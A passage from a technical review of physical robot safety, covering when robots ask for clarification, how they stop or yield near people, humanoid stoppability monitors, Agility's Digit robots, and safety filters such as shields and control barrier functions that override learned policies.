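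For the bench, it seems better to change the first premise so that the arm needs only a next movement that leaves it able to stop, rather than a path that is safe all the way to the fixture. It can then start towards the tray before the worker withdraws her hand, and stop if she doesn't withdraw it. The robot must still yield to her, and her cooperation affects only how soon it finishes, although she can delay it indefinitely by leaving her hand in the tray.

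### Asking what someone wants

A person's wishes can be as unclear as their movements. If a worker tells the robot to put a part "over there" when there are two empty fixtures, one of them beside her other hand, the robot can ask which one she means.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when a robot should ask for help. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model scores each option. The system then uses conformal prediction to set a cut-off from about 400 earlier examples with known answers, so that the options above it include the right one at a chosen rate. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help.

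For example, with a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask a question if the plastic bowl scored 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. It would not ask if the plastic bowl scored 0.85, because no other option could then reach 0.2.

In tests on a real arm that sorted toy food, Ren and colleagues aimed for 75% success and achieved 74%, compared with 38% when the robot never asked for help. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. An uncalibrated method with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72% of steps. Under this rule, a weaker language model makes the robot ask more often but need not make it less reliable. In a kitchen task, the help rate rose from 67% to 86% when the researchers switched to GPT-3.5.

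The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The method also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that people answer its questions accurately.

Many of a robot's questions about what a person wants are unnecessary because different wishes can call for the same action. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the robot plans an action for each plausible intention and asks for help only if the actions differ. This reduced requests for help by 5 to 30% compared with other methods. The same test works for unclear movements. The worker reaching towards the tray may want a screw or a washer, but the arm should move back either way. *LBAP* (2024) also aims to reduce questions, by considering whether the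 robot could carry out each option.

A robot can also use the expected-cost rule to decide when to ask. In *CATWAY* (2026), the robot estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses it. The operator sets the costs. With the example values, executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, asking about a clear one costs 1 and asking about an unsafe one costs 2. The last cost reflects the risk that a person will insist and the robot will give in.

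With these values, the robot executes an instruction if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 5%, refuses it above 60% and asks in between. This assumes that the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, and that correct decisions carry no penalty. As with contact, the limits depend on the penalties. If the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction were 200, the robot would start asking at about 0.5%.

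These rules all require the robot to detect when it is uncertain. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that targeted questions brought the results closer to what users wanted. Its experiments did not involve a moving robot. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) builds question-asking into a VLA model, which clarifies ambiguous instructions through dialogue before it starts to move.

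How easy a question is to answer also matters, because a hard one may lead to a wrong answer or a second question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) presents a method for choosing questions that are easy to answer and rule out many options. For example, a worker can say whether she means the red part more easily than she can give its length.

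An uncertain robot should sometimes take another look before asking the user. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot told to move a lamp whose cord may run through the handle of a glass pitcher. Moving the lamp could pull the pitcher off the table even if the arm never touches it. They argue that if the robot cannot see where the cord goes, it should check from another angle or ask the user before it moves anything.

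A robot can ask a worker what she wants because her wishes will usually outlast the conversation. Asking helps little when her hand is already moving, since she could reach the arm before the robot finished speaking. The robot also has to stay safe while it waits for a reply, and the reply covers only what she wanted when she gave it. If she tells the robot to carry on and then reaches into the tray for a screw she has dropped, it still has to yield to her hand.

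## What the robot does when it yields

When the worker at the bench has her hand in the tray, the obvious way for the robot arm to yield is to stop. This works if the arm stops in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without endangering anyone. Almost any standstill above an empty bench is safe, but in some other situations a robot that simply stops can injure someone or go on injuring them.

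### When stopping does harm

Suppose the gripper has pinned the worker's hand to the table. If the arm stops with the tissue compressed by 2 mm, it keeps pressing with a force of 150 N, based on the standard's stiffness of 75 N/mm for a hand. This is above the 140 N limit for lasting contact. Cutting the power may not free her, because the brakes on most industrial arms lock the joints when the power goes off. The arm has to move about 2 mm back the way it came.

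*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compared several responses to clamping on a parallel robot, in which several chains of links move a single platform. The robot made contact at 0.05 m/s. Going limp, so that the motors only carried the robot's own weight, did not end the contact. Backing away ended it fastest, and adding a movement that opened the angle between the links slowed the release.

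A humanoid in mid-step has one foot in the air and its weight moving forward. If it freezes, it may tip over, so it has to put the foot down before it stops. If it loses power, it falls, and a robot 1.7 m tall could hit anyone within about 1.7 m.

A robot arm that brakes to avoid a person can still scald them if it is carrying hot coffee. The bench arm decelerates at 2.5 m/s². Steady braking at that rate tilts the surface of a liquid by about 14°, enough to bring coffee to the rim of a mug with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the top. If the braking starts suddenly, the coffee swings about twice as far and spills. Braking at 1.2 m/s² would just keep the coffee in the mug, but the arm would need 0.42 m instead of 0.20 m to stop from 1 m/s.

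*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes a better compromise. Its controller models the liquid as a pendulum and repeatedly calculates the quickest stop that keeps the liquid's tilt within a limit. It can also tilt the container to follow the liquid. In one of the tests, cited by Tsai and colleagues, a Franka arm that ignored the liquid stopped in 0.73 s, but the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 s and the water tilted by 5.3°. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.22 m in the extra 0.14 s, so the robot has to start stopping when they are at least that much further away.

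The method assumes that the liquid is level relative to its container when the stop begins, so Hynninen and Kyrki use it with planners that avoid sloshing. A learned policy that jerks the mug around would break this assumption.

A robot helping a patient out of bed cannot treat contact as a reason to let go. If it goes limp, the patient may fall. If it stops and holds, the patient may be left half standing, a position they can't keep up for long. The safe state is probably the patient sitting or lying down, which the robot can reach only by continuing to move.

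### Three categories of stop

Machine designers distinguish three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Where it fits | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | An arm with good brakes and a secure load, especially if its motor control has failed | A humanoid falls; a trapped hand stays trapped |
| 1 | The robot makes a controlled stop, then power goes off | A humanoid that can sit down first; an arm carrying coffee, if its brakes and gripper hold without power | A final posture that needs power, such as standing |
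| 2 | The robot makes a controlled stop and keeps its power | A trapped hand, a supported patient or a humanoid that must stay standing | A control fault can move the robot again |

A category 2 stop lets the robot back away from a trapped hand or lower a patient into a chair. It needs a monitored standstill, a safety function that detects any unintended movement.

Categories 1 and 2 work only if the robot can still control its own motion. If a fault in that control caused the danger, an arm can fall back on category 0. A humanoid has no equally good last resort, because cutting its power makes it fall.

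### Seven fallbacks and their conditions

**Slowing down** is the easiest fallback to reverse. It is safe if the new speed leaves the robot enough room to stop, or if contact at that speed would be harmless. It doesn't help if the robot is already squeezing someone's hand.

**Stopping** requires a clear braking path, a secure load and a stable final posture. Where the robot stops also matters, because a humanoid that blocks an emergency exit creates a new hazard.

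**Holding** means actively keeping a position or a grip. It suits an arm that has a part halfway into a fixture. The motors must sustain the load without overheating, and nobody must be caught in the grip. A policy can learn to hold still near people, but a safety function can't rely on the policy having learned this.

**Releasing** is right when the gripper has closed on someone's finger, but usually wrong when the gripper is holding something above a person. A 1 kg part that falls 5 cm gains about 0.49 J, the SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the hand.

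**Backing away** requires free space behind the robot. The path the arm just followed is a good first choice, although a second worker may have stepped into it. Outside a clamping emergency, the retreat must respect the same distance and speed limits as any other movement. Backing away could also clamp a trapped person more tightly if the robot misjudges where the contact is. *SafePR* (2025), another system for parallel robots, retracts the robot from a collision but opens the robot's structure if a neural network classifies the contact as clamping.

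**Crouching or sitting** can put a legged robot in a posture that it holds without power. The robot needs enough time to get down, a suitable floor, and no one in the space its body and load will move through.

**Asking for help** is safe only if the robot is already in a state it can maintain until help arrives. It also has to stay still while the helper approaches.

The best fallback can change several times during one task. At the bench, an arm with an empty gripper can stop. If it is carrying a metal sheet, it should stop and keep hold of the sheet. If it is pressing on the worker's hand, it should back up slightly. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that interrupting a robot partway through a physical action can create a new risk. He recommends defining an approved exit for each situation and testing the exits by interrupting the robot at random points.

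A robot that yields does not have to finish its task. Tsai and colleagues count an unfinished delivery as "safe non-completion" if it ends in a stable state without harm. If someone cancels the delivery of a hot drink, the robot still has to put the drink down safely.

### How Digit learned to stop

In *Built for the Real World*, the US company Agility Robotics explains that the third generation of Digit, its two-legged industrial humanoid, had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. Fixed arms commonly cut power as a precaution when they lose the signal from such a controller, but losing it created a new hazard for Digit because the robot would fall over.

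Agility later put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which also operates when communication is lost. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling. The new controller includes safety functions at performance level d, but that rating does not measure how reliably the robot keeps its balance. A safety controller of this kind normally runs simple logic, so staying upright during the stop presumably still depends on Digit's motion software.

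Even with these changes, Agility says every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Its next model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. The company calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people while keeping a safe distance. It has not claimed that Digit 5 can safely touch people.

Agility says its Digit 5 robot, unveiled in September 2026, responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the choice depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. In a promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

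Having several responses makes sense because sitting takes time. If sitting took 2 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m before the robot finished. Someone who appeared from behind a shelf 1.5 m away would reach the robot while it was still moving, so standing still might be safer in that case.

There is much less evidence from use. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how Digit 5 will behave when a person walks up to it. The article also reports that legged humanoids are less predictable around people than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk.

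In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's interviewee says cooperative safety is a hard problem that the company has solved. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Digit 5 is not due to ship until 2027, so this remains a company claim. Koetsier adds that a partner, FORT Robotics, will supply a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot, and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. This again places part of the safety system outside the robot, so what happens when the link fails will matter as much as it did before.

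### Whether a humanoid can stop from where it is

A humanoid could check continuously whether a stop would succeed if it began now. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this for a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. Its fallback was to stand with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position.

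The network estimates the probability that the robot would reach that posture within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit. To produce training data, the researchers put a simulated robot into states from the task, triggered the fallback and recorded whether it succeeded. They then took extra samples where the network made the largest errors. This gave nearly the same accuracy on unsafe states as sampling evenly, with about 40% less data.

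In simulation, the stop failed from about 28% of evenly sampled states. Most failures happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, because its upper body hit something while its legs stood still. The fallback did not account for nearby objects, so choosing a better final posture might prevent many of these failures.

A threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. The last two columns below apply the monitor's measured accuracy to 1,000 states, of which 280 are unsafe to stop from.

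| Setting | Safe states passed | Unsafe states caught | Needless warnings | Missed unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 62.1% | 99.4% | 273 | 2 |
| Strict | 88.3% | 96.5% | 84 | 10 |
| Balanced | 93.6% | 94.1% | 46 | 17 |
| Loosest | 98.9% | 81.5% | 8 | 52 |

At the strictest setting, the monitor catches nearly every unsafe state but also flags more than a third of the safe ones. On five new runs of the real robot, it caught 94.1% of unsafe states and flagged 30% of safe ones. It may miss more unsafe states on unfamiliar floors. In simulations with a wider range of friction, including grippier floors, a version of the monitor caught 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data.

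SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions, depends on the hardware and on how often dangerous failures occur in use, as well as on accuracy. Sun and colleagues' argument that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2 is therefore too strong. Their figure also comes from simulation, and the real robot did worse.

They also propose that the monitor trigger the fallback when its confidence drops too low. But the robot shouldn't respond to a warning that it can't stop safely by stopping immediately. Either the warning has to come while the robot can still stop safely, or the robot has to return to a state where it can before stopping. Sun and colleagues suggest the second option as future work.

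Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one policy to bring the same model of robot to an upright standstill and two networks to predict whether the policy would succeed. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have predicted success in each of the last five readings, which span about 0.1 s. Otherwise it goes down in a fall damped by making its joints resist motion.

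The stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that began from recorded human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 m/s, but became much less reliable at around 2 to 3 m/s. A humanoid that may have to yield therefore has a good reason to stay well below those speeds.

The decision rule can make the robot fall more often, which matters near people. In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stay upright led to 797 failures. The rule let the robot attempt only 31 of those 797 stops, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. If every rejected stop ends in a damped fall, the total rises from 797 failures to 2,288 falls. A damped fall may do less damage to the robot, but nearly three times as many falls could easily be worse for a person standing beside it, particularly since neither network receives any information about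 where people are.

The researchers also made 150 attempts on a real robot. On the three easiest of five movements, the robot failed one to three times in 30, and on the hardest it failed 28 times. They did not record the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own output, which weakens this check.

### Starting again

Once the robot has yielded safely, it needs a rule for resuming. If the worker stands on the boundary of the bench's 1.48 m fixed zone, the arm may stop and start repeatedly, as it can when its forecast fluctuates. One remedy is to stop at 1.48 m but resume only when she is beyond 1.70 m. Another is to change the speed gradually with distance, so that a small error produces only a small change in speed.

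Waiting before resuming also helps. When Long and colleagues required five readings to agree instead of relying on one, the share of doomed stops that their rule approved fell from 14.3% to 3.9%. An arm could similarly yield at the first reading that shows a person too close and resume only after every reading for 2 s has shown enough space.

The wait has to be longer than the tracker's usual dropouts, but each extra second keeps the arm still for longer. If the worker reaches into the tray 60 times an hour, a 2 s wait adds 2 minutes of standstill per hour and a 10 s wait adds 10 minutes. Even 10 s is too short if she is crouching behind the pallet, so the arm should stay still until a camera has checked behind it.

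The policy also needs to observe the scene again before it moves. Any waypoints it computed before the stop may now pass through her arm, so the controller should discard them. Tsai and colleagues similarly point out that when a robot resumes an interrupted household task, an earlier approval may no longer be valid. Restarting slowly gives everyone more time to correct a mistake.

People nearby need to know that the robot is about to move. According to Claims Journal, Digit 5 gives visual and audible cues before it moves. If a worker needs 1 s to notice a light and 0.5 s to withdraw her hand, the light has to come on at least 1.5 s before the arm moves. She may miss the signal because she is wearing ear protection or facing the other way, so the robot can't treat the signal as proof that she has moved.

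A learned policy may signal a move to the left and then change its plan. The controller could prevent this by allowing only the announced movement until the robot gives a new signal, but it should still let the robot stop at any time.

Needless stops can also undermine safety. Suppose an arm stops without reason every 10 minutes, and somebody comes too close twice in an eight-hour shift. Of the 50 stops the worker sees, 48 are needless. She may reasonably conclude that a stop means nothing, and she or her supervisor may try to cover the sensor or switch off the stopping function. This risk is plausible, but Sun's and Long's groups tested robots rather than workplaces, so we can't tell from their results how often it happens.

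A factory could measure the problem of needless stops by recording the cause of every stop and checking whether workers have altered or blocked the safeguards. If needless stops are common, improving the sensing or slowing the robot earlier and more gently is better than making the detector less sensitive.

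## Safety filters that override a learned policy

A robot has to yield even when its policy outputs a command to keep going. A safety filter between the policy and the motors makes this possible by changing or replacing any command it cannot show to be safe.

### Why put yielding outside the policy

An assessor can check a safety filter even if they cannot check every motion the learned policy might produce. At the bench, the filter's inputs would be the policy's command, the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the worker's measured position. An engineer can work out how the filter responds to any command, including the worst one, without knowing why the policy produced it.

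Engineers can also keep the same filter when they retrain or replace the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes this advantage, but also notes that the guarantee covers only the filtered commands. The policy itself is no safer, so the filter has to stay in place when the robot is deployed.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on varied demonstrations of putting a sponge in a basket, then tested them with an obstacle in the way. With a safety filter, neither version hit the obstacle. Without the filter, they collided in 20% and 35% of runs, rising to 50% and 65% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

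A safety filter can enforce only rules that someone can express as a calculation, such as staying 0.25 m from the nearest part of a person's body. "Don't startle people" can't be expressed that way, so some kinds of considerate behaviour still have to come from the learned policy.

### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a shield for a six-jointed arm working at a table beside a person. A slow policy chooses where the arm should go, and a fast loop checks whether it can go there safely:

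1. Five times a second, the policy outputs a target posture for the arm.
2. A planner calculates a smooth path from the current posture to the target.
3. Every 4 ms, the shield takes the next short step along that path and adds a full braking manoeuvre, which slows the arm to a standstill along the same path.
4. The shield calculates the person's reachable set for the whole time until the arm would have stopped. It also calculates the space the arm would sweep through.
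5. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step and the shield stores the braking manoeuvre.
6. If they overlap, the arm follows the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle. The shield keeps looking for a safe way to resume.

The shield makes about 50 checks for each policy output, and each check takes 0.5 ms on average. If a hand starts moving, the shield can therefore respond long before the policy produces a new target.

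The arm moves gently in normal operation but brakes much harder. With the published limits, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s takes about 1.1 s to stop gently and about 0.23 s to stop hard. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 2.3 m during the gentle stop and 0.45 m during the hard one, so hard braking lets the arm keep working with someone much closer.

The safety proof is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose it is moving and has a verified braking manoeuvre stored. In the next cycle, the shield either verifies another step along with a new braking manoeuvre or uses the stored one. In both cases the arm still has a verified way to stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

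The stored manoeuvre remains valid because the shield has already checked it against every movement the person could make before the arm stops. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee would be the same if the network produced random targets, as it nearly did at the start of training.

### What the proof assumes, and how the shield performed

The proof assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, that the sensors locate every joint of the person's body to within a known error, and that the robot arm follows its planned trajectory exactly.

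The shield's assumptions about the worker's speed, the measurement error and the arm's tracking can each fail at the bench. If the worker grabs for a falling part at 3 m/s, her hand can travel 0.68 m in 0.23 s, which is 0.23 m beyond the edge of her reachable set. If a pallet hides her hands, the measurement error has no known limit. A heavy part can make the arm lag behind its plan or overshoot while braking. Thumm and Althoff note that a shield can allow for imperfect tracking by enlarging the space it reserves for the arm, but somebody must first measure how large the deviations get.

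Thumm and Althoff also assume in their proof that a stationary robot is harmless, so they count a person walking into one as a "safe collision". A humanoid would need a different final state and a verified manoeuvre to reach it.

A test in simulation compared a policy trained with the shield to one trained without it. The simulated person replayed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing.

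In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random postures. The unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, whereas the shielded one caused none. Both reached the goal about 65% of the time. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

In the second case, the shortest path to the goal went through the person. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, while the unshielded policy never learned to reach the goal and still collided in about 25% of episodes at the end of training. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy probably had few chances to learn what to do beyond the point of contact.

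The absence of dangerous collisions confirms that the software behaved as proved in a simulation that met the proof's assumptions. It doesn't show how often a real workplace would violate those assumptions. The recorded person also couldn't step aside, which may have increased both the collisions and the timeouts.

The later SARA shield builds on this cycle but also permits low-energy contact.

### Control barrier functions

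A control barrier function (CBF) is a number, h, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. When h is large, the robot may approach danger quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may decrease, and once h reaches zero, it may not fall any further. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

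Suppose the bench arm can move only towards the worker or away from her, and must stay at least 0.25 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.25. When the arm approaches at speed v and she stands still, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.25). If she walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, h also falls by that amount, and the limit becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.25) − 1.6. With γ = 2 per second, the limits are:

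| Distance | h | Worker standing still | Worker approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.25 m | Approach at up to 2.5 m/s | Approach at up to 0.9 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.75 m | Approach at up to 1.5 m/s | Back away at 0.1 m/s or more |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | Approach at up to 0.5 m/s | Back away at 1.1 m/s or more |
| 0.25 m | 0 | Stop | Back away at 1.6 m/s or more |

If the policy commands the arm to move at 1 m/s towards a stationary worker, the filter does not change the command until the arm is 0.75 m from her, and then slows it gradually. If she walks towards the arm, the filter can make it retreat, which Thumm and Althoff's shield never does.

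Because a real arm can move in many directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find, among the commands that satisfy the safety condition, the one closest to the policy's. It may remove the part of the motion directed at the worker and keep the part that goes past her, so the arm swerves around her.

This simple h doesn't account for the arm's braking limit. In the example, the arm has to decelerate at γ times its speed, or 2 m/s² from 1 m/s, which is within the bench arm's limits. With γ = 3 it would need 3 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver, and would violate the condition even though the calculation appeared to protect her. To be sound, a barrier function for a heavy robot has to include the stopping distance.

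### Building the separation rule into a barrier

Parma and colleagues defined h as the smallest distance there would be between the person and the arm during a full stop, minus the 0.25 m minimum gap. They calculated that distance from the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of a fixed walking speed.

In the 15,000 s simulations, the standard speed limiter could only slow the arm along its path. The first barrier controller let the arm swerve freely. The second could also slow the arm, but it limited how far each joint could deviate.

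| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average pace along path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limiter | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| First barrier controller | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Second barrier controller | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

A lap took about 6 minutes with the speed limiter, 15 seconds with the first barrier controller and 19 seconds with the second. The first barrier controller was faster than the second but less accurate, with a mean path error of 3.8 cm compared with 1.4 cm. It also missed over a third of its waypoints, and an arm that does this may complete a lap without picking anything up.

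The second controller's limit on deviation may have contributed little to its accuracy. The published limit is 4.43 rad for the first two joints, about 70% of a full turn, and wider for the others. Unless that is a misprint, the arm probably stayed near its path because it could slow down and because the controller penalised path errors.

The barrier controllers also differed from the speed limiter in two ways. They could leave the path, and they used measured human motion, whereas the speed limiter assumed someone was always walking towards the arm. Some of the gain therefore came from being less cautious about a person standing still.

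In the bench example, with the worker 1.0 m away, the standard rule allows the arm to approach at 0.56 m/s. If she is standing still, the new h stays non-negative at approach speeds up to about 1.6 m/s. If she then stepped forward at 1.6 m/s and the arm could only brake, it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reached her. This is a worst case, because real people need time to speed up, but the fixed walking speed covers it.

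A recording from the real arm shows a milder form of the problem. Sometimes h was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. Parma and colleagues explain that h had fallen faster than the estimate of the person's motion could follow, and that the arm could not reverse immediately. It was braking or turning away, and often began to retreat soon afterwards. They suggest a larger minimum gap. They also conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but this recording does not support such a strong claim.

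The software failed to find a command within its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 Hz. When this happened, it repeated the previous command. A single missed deadline hardly matters, because an arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm in one cycle, but a long run of them would be dangerous.

These tests used a planned pick-and-place path, so they don't show how a learned policy would cope with being pushed off course.

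### Braking along the path beside real people

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested a safety filter called PACS on diffusion policies, which generate motions by gradually refining random noise. Such a policy outputs a series of short movements at once. PACS joins these into one smooth trajectory and checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm could still stop safely. If it couldn't, PACS slows or stops the arm without leaving the trajectory.

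An arm that brakes this way passes through the same postures as in the demonstrations, only later. The researchers also left speed out of the policy's inputs, giving it only camera images and joint angles, so that slowing the arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations.

A Franka arm performed three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took others from the same table, taking blocks from a person's hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The sorting task allowed no contact while the arm was moving, and the other two limited the energy of any contact. The measured feeding runs used a hole in a printed face as the mouth, and a real person took part in feeding only in a demonstration.

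Without the filter, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs but broke the safety rules 56% of the time, and every run had at least one violation. With the filter, they succeeded in 80% of runs and broke no rules. A violation could mean moving while contact was possible, so the 56% doesn't measure how often the arm hit people. The filter enforces the same rules used to count violations, so the lack of violations mainly shows that it worked as designed.

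On the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a CBF filter, which often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. In simulation, the success rates were 69% and 4%. Sorting was also slightly faster with PACS, taking 32.6 s on average against 35.8 s with the CBF filter, because the policy usually needed a few seconds to recover after the filter pushed the arm off course.

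### Filters for vision-language-action models

Three research groups published CBF filters for VLA models in 2026. All three used π0.5 and tested it on versions of SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles close to the target or in the robot's way.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Depth sensors map occupied space, and software calculates a function h that is zero at every detected surface and positive in the gaps between surfaces. This works for objects of any shape, without anyone having to name them.

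*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm against one hazard. A vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start, a detector locates it, and software tracks its position from small movements in the camera image.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects only the gripper. To avoid steering the arm away from the policy's target object, the filter identifies that object from the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of an image influence the output. It treats every other tracked object as an obstacle.

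| Filter | What it protects | What it must perceive | Collisions without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | All occupied space, using two LiDARs and two stereo cameras on the real robot | 76.9% and 8.8%, static obstacles |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | The position of one named hazard | 65.6% and 27.3%, mostly moving hazards |
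| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Every movable object and the policy's current target | 76.3% and 26.9%, moving obstacles |

The groups used different obstacles and definitions of a collision, so the rates are not directly comparable. Comparisons within each study are more useful. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the calculation, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. When Agarwal protected only the gripper, collisions with static hazards rose from 25.2% to 31.3%. Park and colleagues also tested a filter that located the obstacle only once. Moving obstacles still caused collisions in 70.8% of runs, almost as many as with no filter.

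Protecting more of the robot did not always help it complete tasks. With the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, the robot had about a third as many collisions as with an earlier filter that guarded only the gripper, but with either filter it completed just over half the tasks without a collision. On one group of tasks, the newer filter reduced overall success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept making the robot reach for objects that the filter would not let it touch.

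Two of the groups ran hardware tests with people. Agarwal used a small SO-101 arm while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed the task in 11. Without it, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs and completed the task in 13. Wilkinson and colleagues had a Franka arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. h stayed positive, and the arm resumed once the space was clear. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one continuous trial.

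None of these results establishes that the filters would protect the worker at the bench. The simulated hazards in Agarwal's tests moved at 0.05 m/s, while a person walks at about 1.6 m/s. The tracker updated every 0.25 s, and a person walking at that speed covers 0.40 m between updates. It also rejects sudden jumps as errors, so it might ignore a fast-moving hand.

The exemptions are a bigger concern, because a robot has to touch its target and the filter has to permit contact there. Wilkinson and colleagues do this by clearing their map inside a box around the object to pick up and another around the place to put it down. If the worker's hand were inside one of those boxes, the software could erase it from the map along with the object. The tracker that Park and colleagues use detects movable objects, so it may miss her hand unless someone adds hands to its training. A factory would need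 a separate person detector with no exemptions, and a rule that gives the person priority over the target when both are in the same place.

### People the filter cannot detect

If its sensors fail to detect a worker, a shield or a barrier protects her no better than the separation formula does, because its safety proof relies on her measured position. A filter that shares a camera with the policy is likely to miss her whenever the policy does, so the filter should have at least one sensor that the policy does not use.

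Treating hidden space as occupied covers some of these cases but is less useful close to the arm, where software has to distinguish a person from the robot itself. Wilkinson and colleagues discard readings within a few centimetres of the arm, because otherwise the arm would try to avoid itself. They argue that this loses nothing as long as the robot keeps its distance, but a hand already resting on its forearm could disappear from the map.

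A filter can also detect a hazard but misjudge its location. Agarwal found that when a hazard moved 50 mm after the filter had fixed its position, the filter lost about 72% of its benefit. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded the wrong object throughout.

Occasional large errors can make a safety filter less effective even when its typical error is small. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter that simulates the policy's next half-second of movement before the robot carries it out. With perfect knowledge of the scene, the filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two sets of tabletop tasks. With a camera-based estimate whose median error was only 0.56 mm, it kept 6.5 points less of that gain than with random errors of about the same median size, because one camera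 reading in ten was wrong by more than 3.4 mm. In those tests, pushing an object by 5 mm counted as unsafe. A robot that keeps 0.25 m from people can ignore errors of a few millimetres, but its margin also has to cover the worst readings, not just the typical one.

### When no command is safe

Suppose the worker is 1.0 m in front of the arm and walking towards it. According to the table above, the arm must back away at 0.1 m/s. But a colleague is standing 0.28 m behind the arm, and the same condition limits its speed towards him to 0.06 m/s. No speed satisfies both limits, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

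The published filters respond differently when they find no safe option. The filter from Parma and colleagues brakes as hard as the motors allow, and the one from Park and colleagues commands the gripper to stop moving. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command and logs the event. That may be acceptable for a research prototype near a bottle, but near a person it removes the filter's protection.

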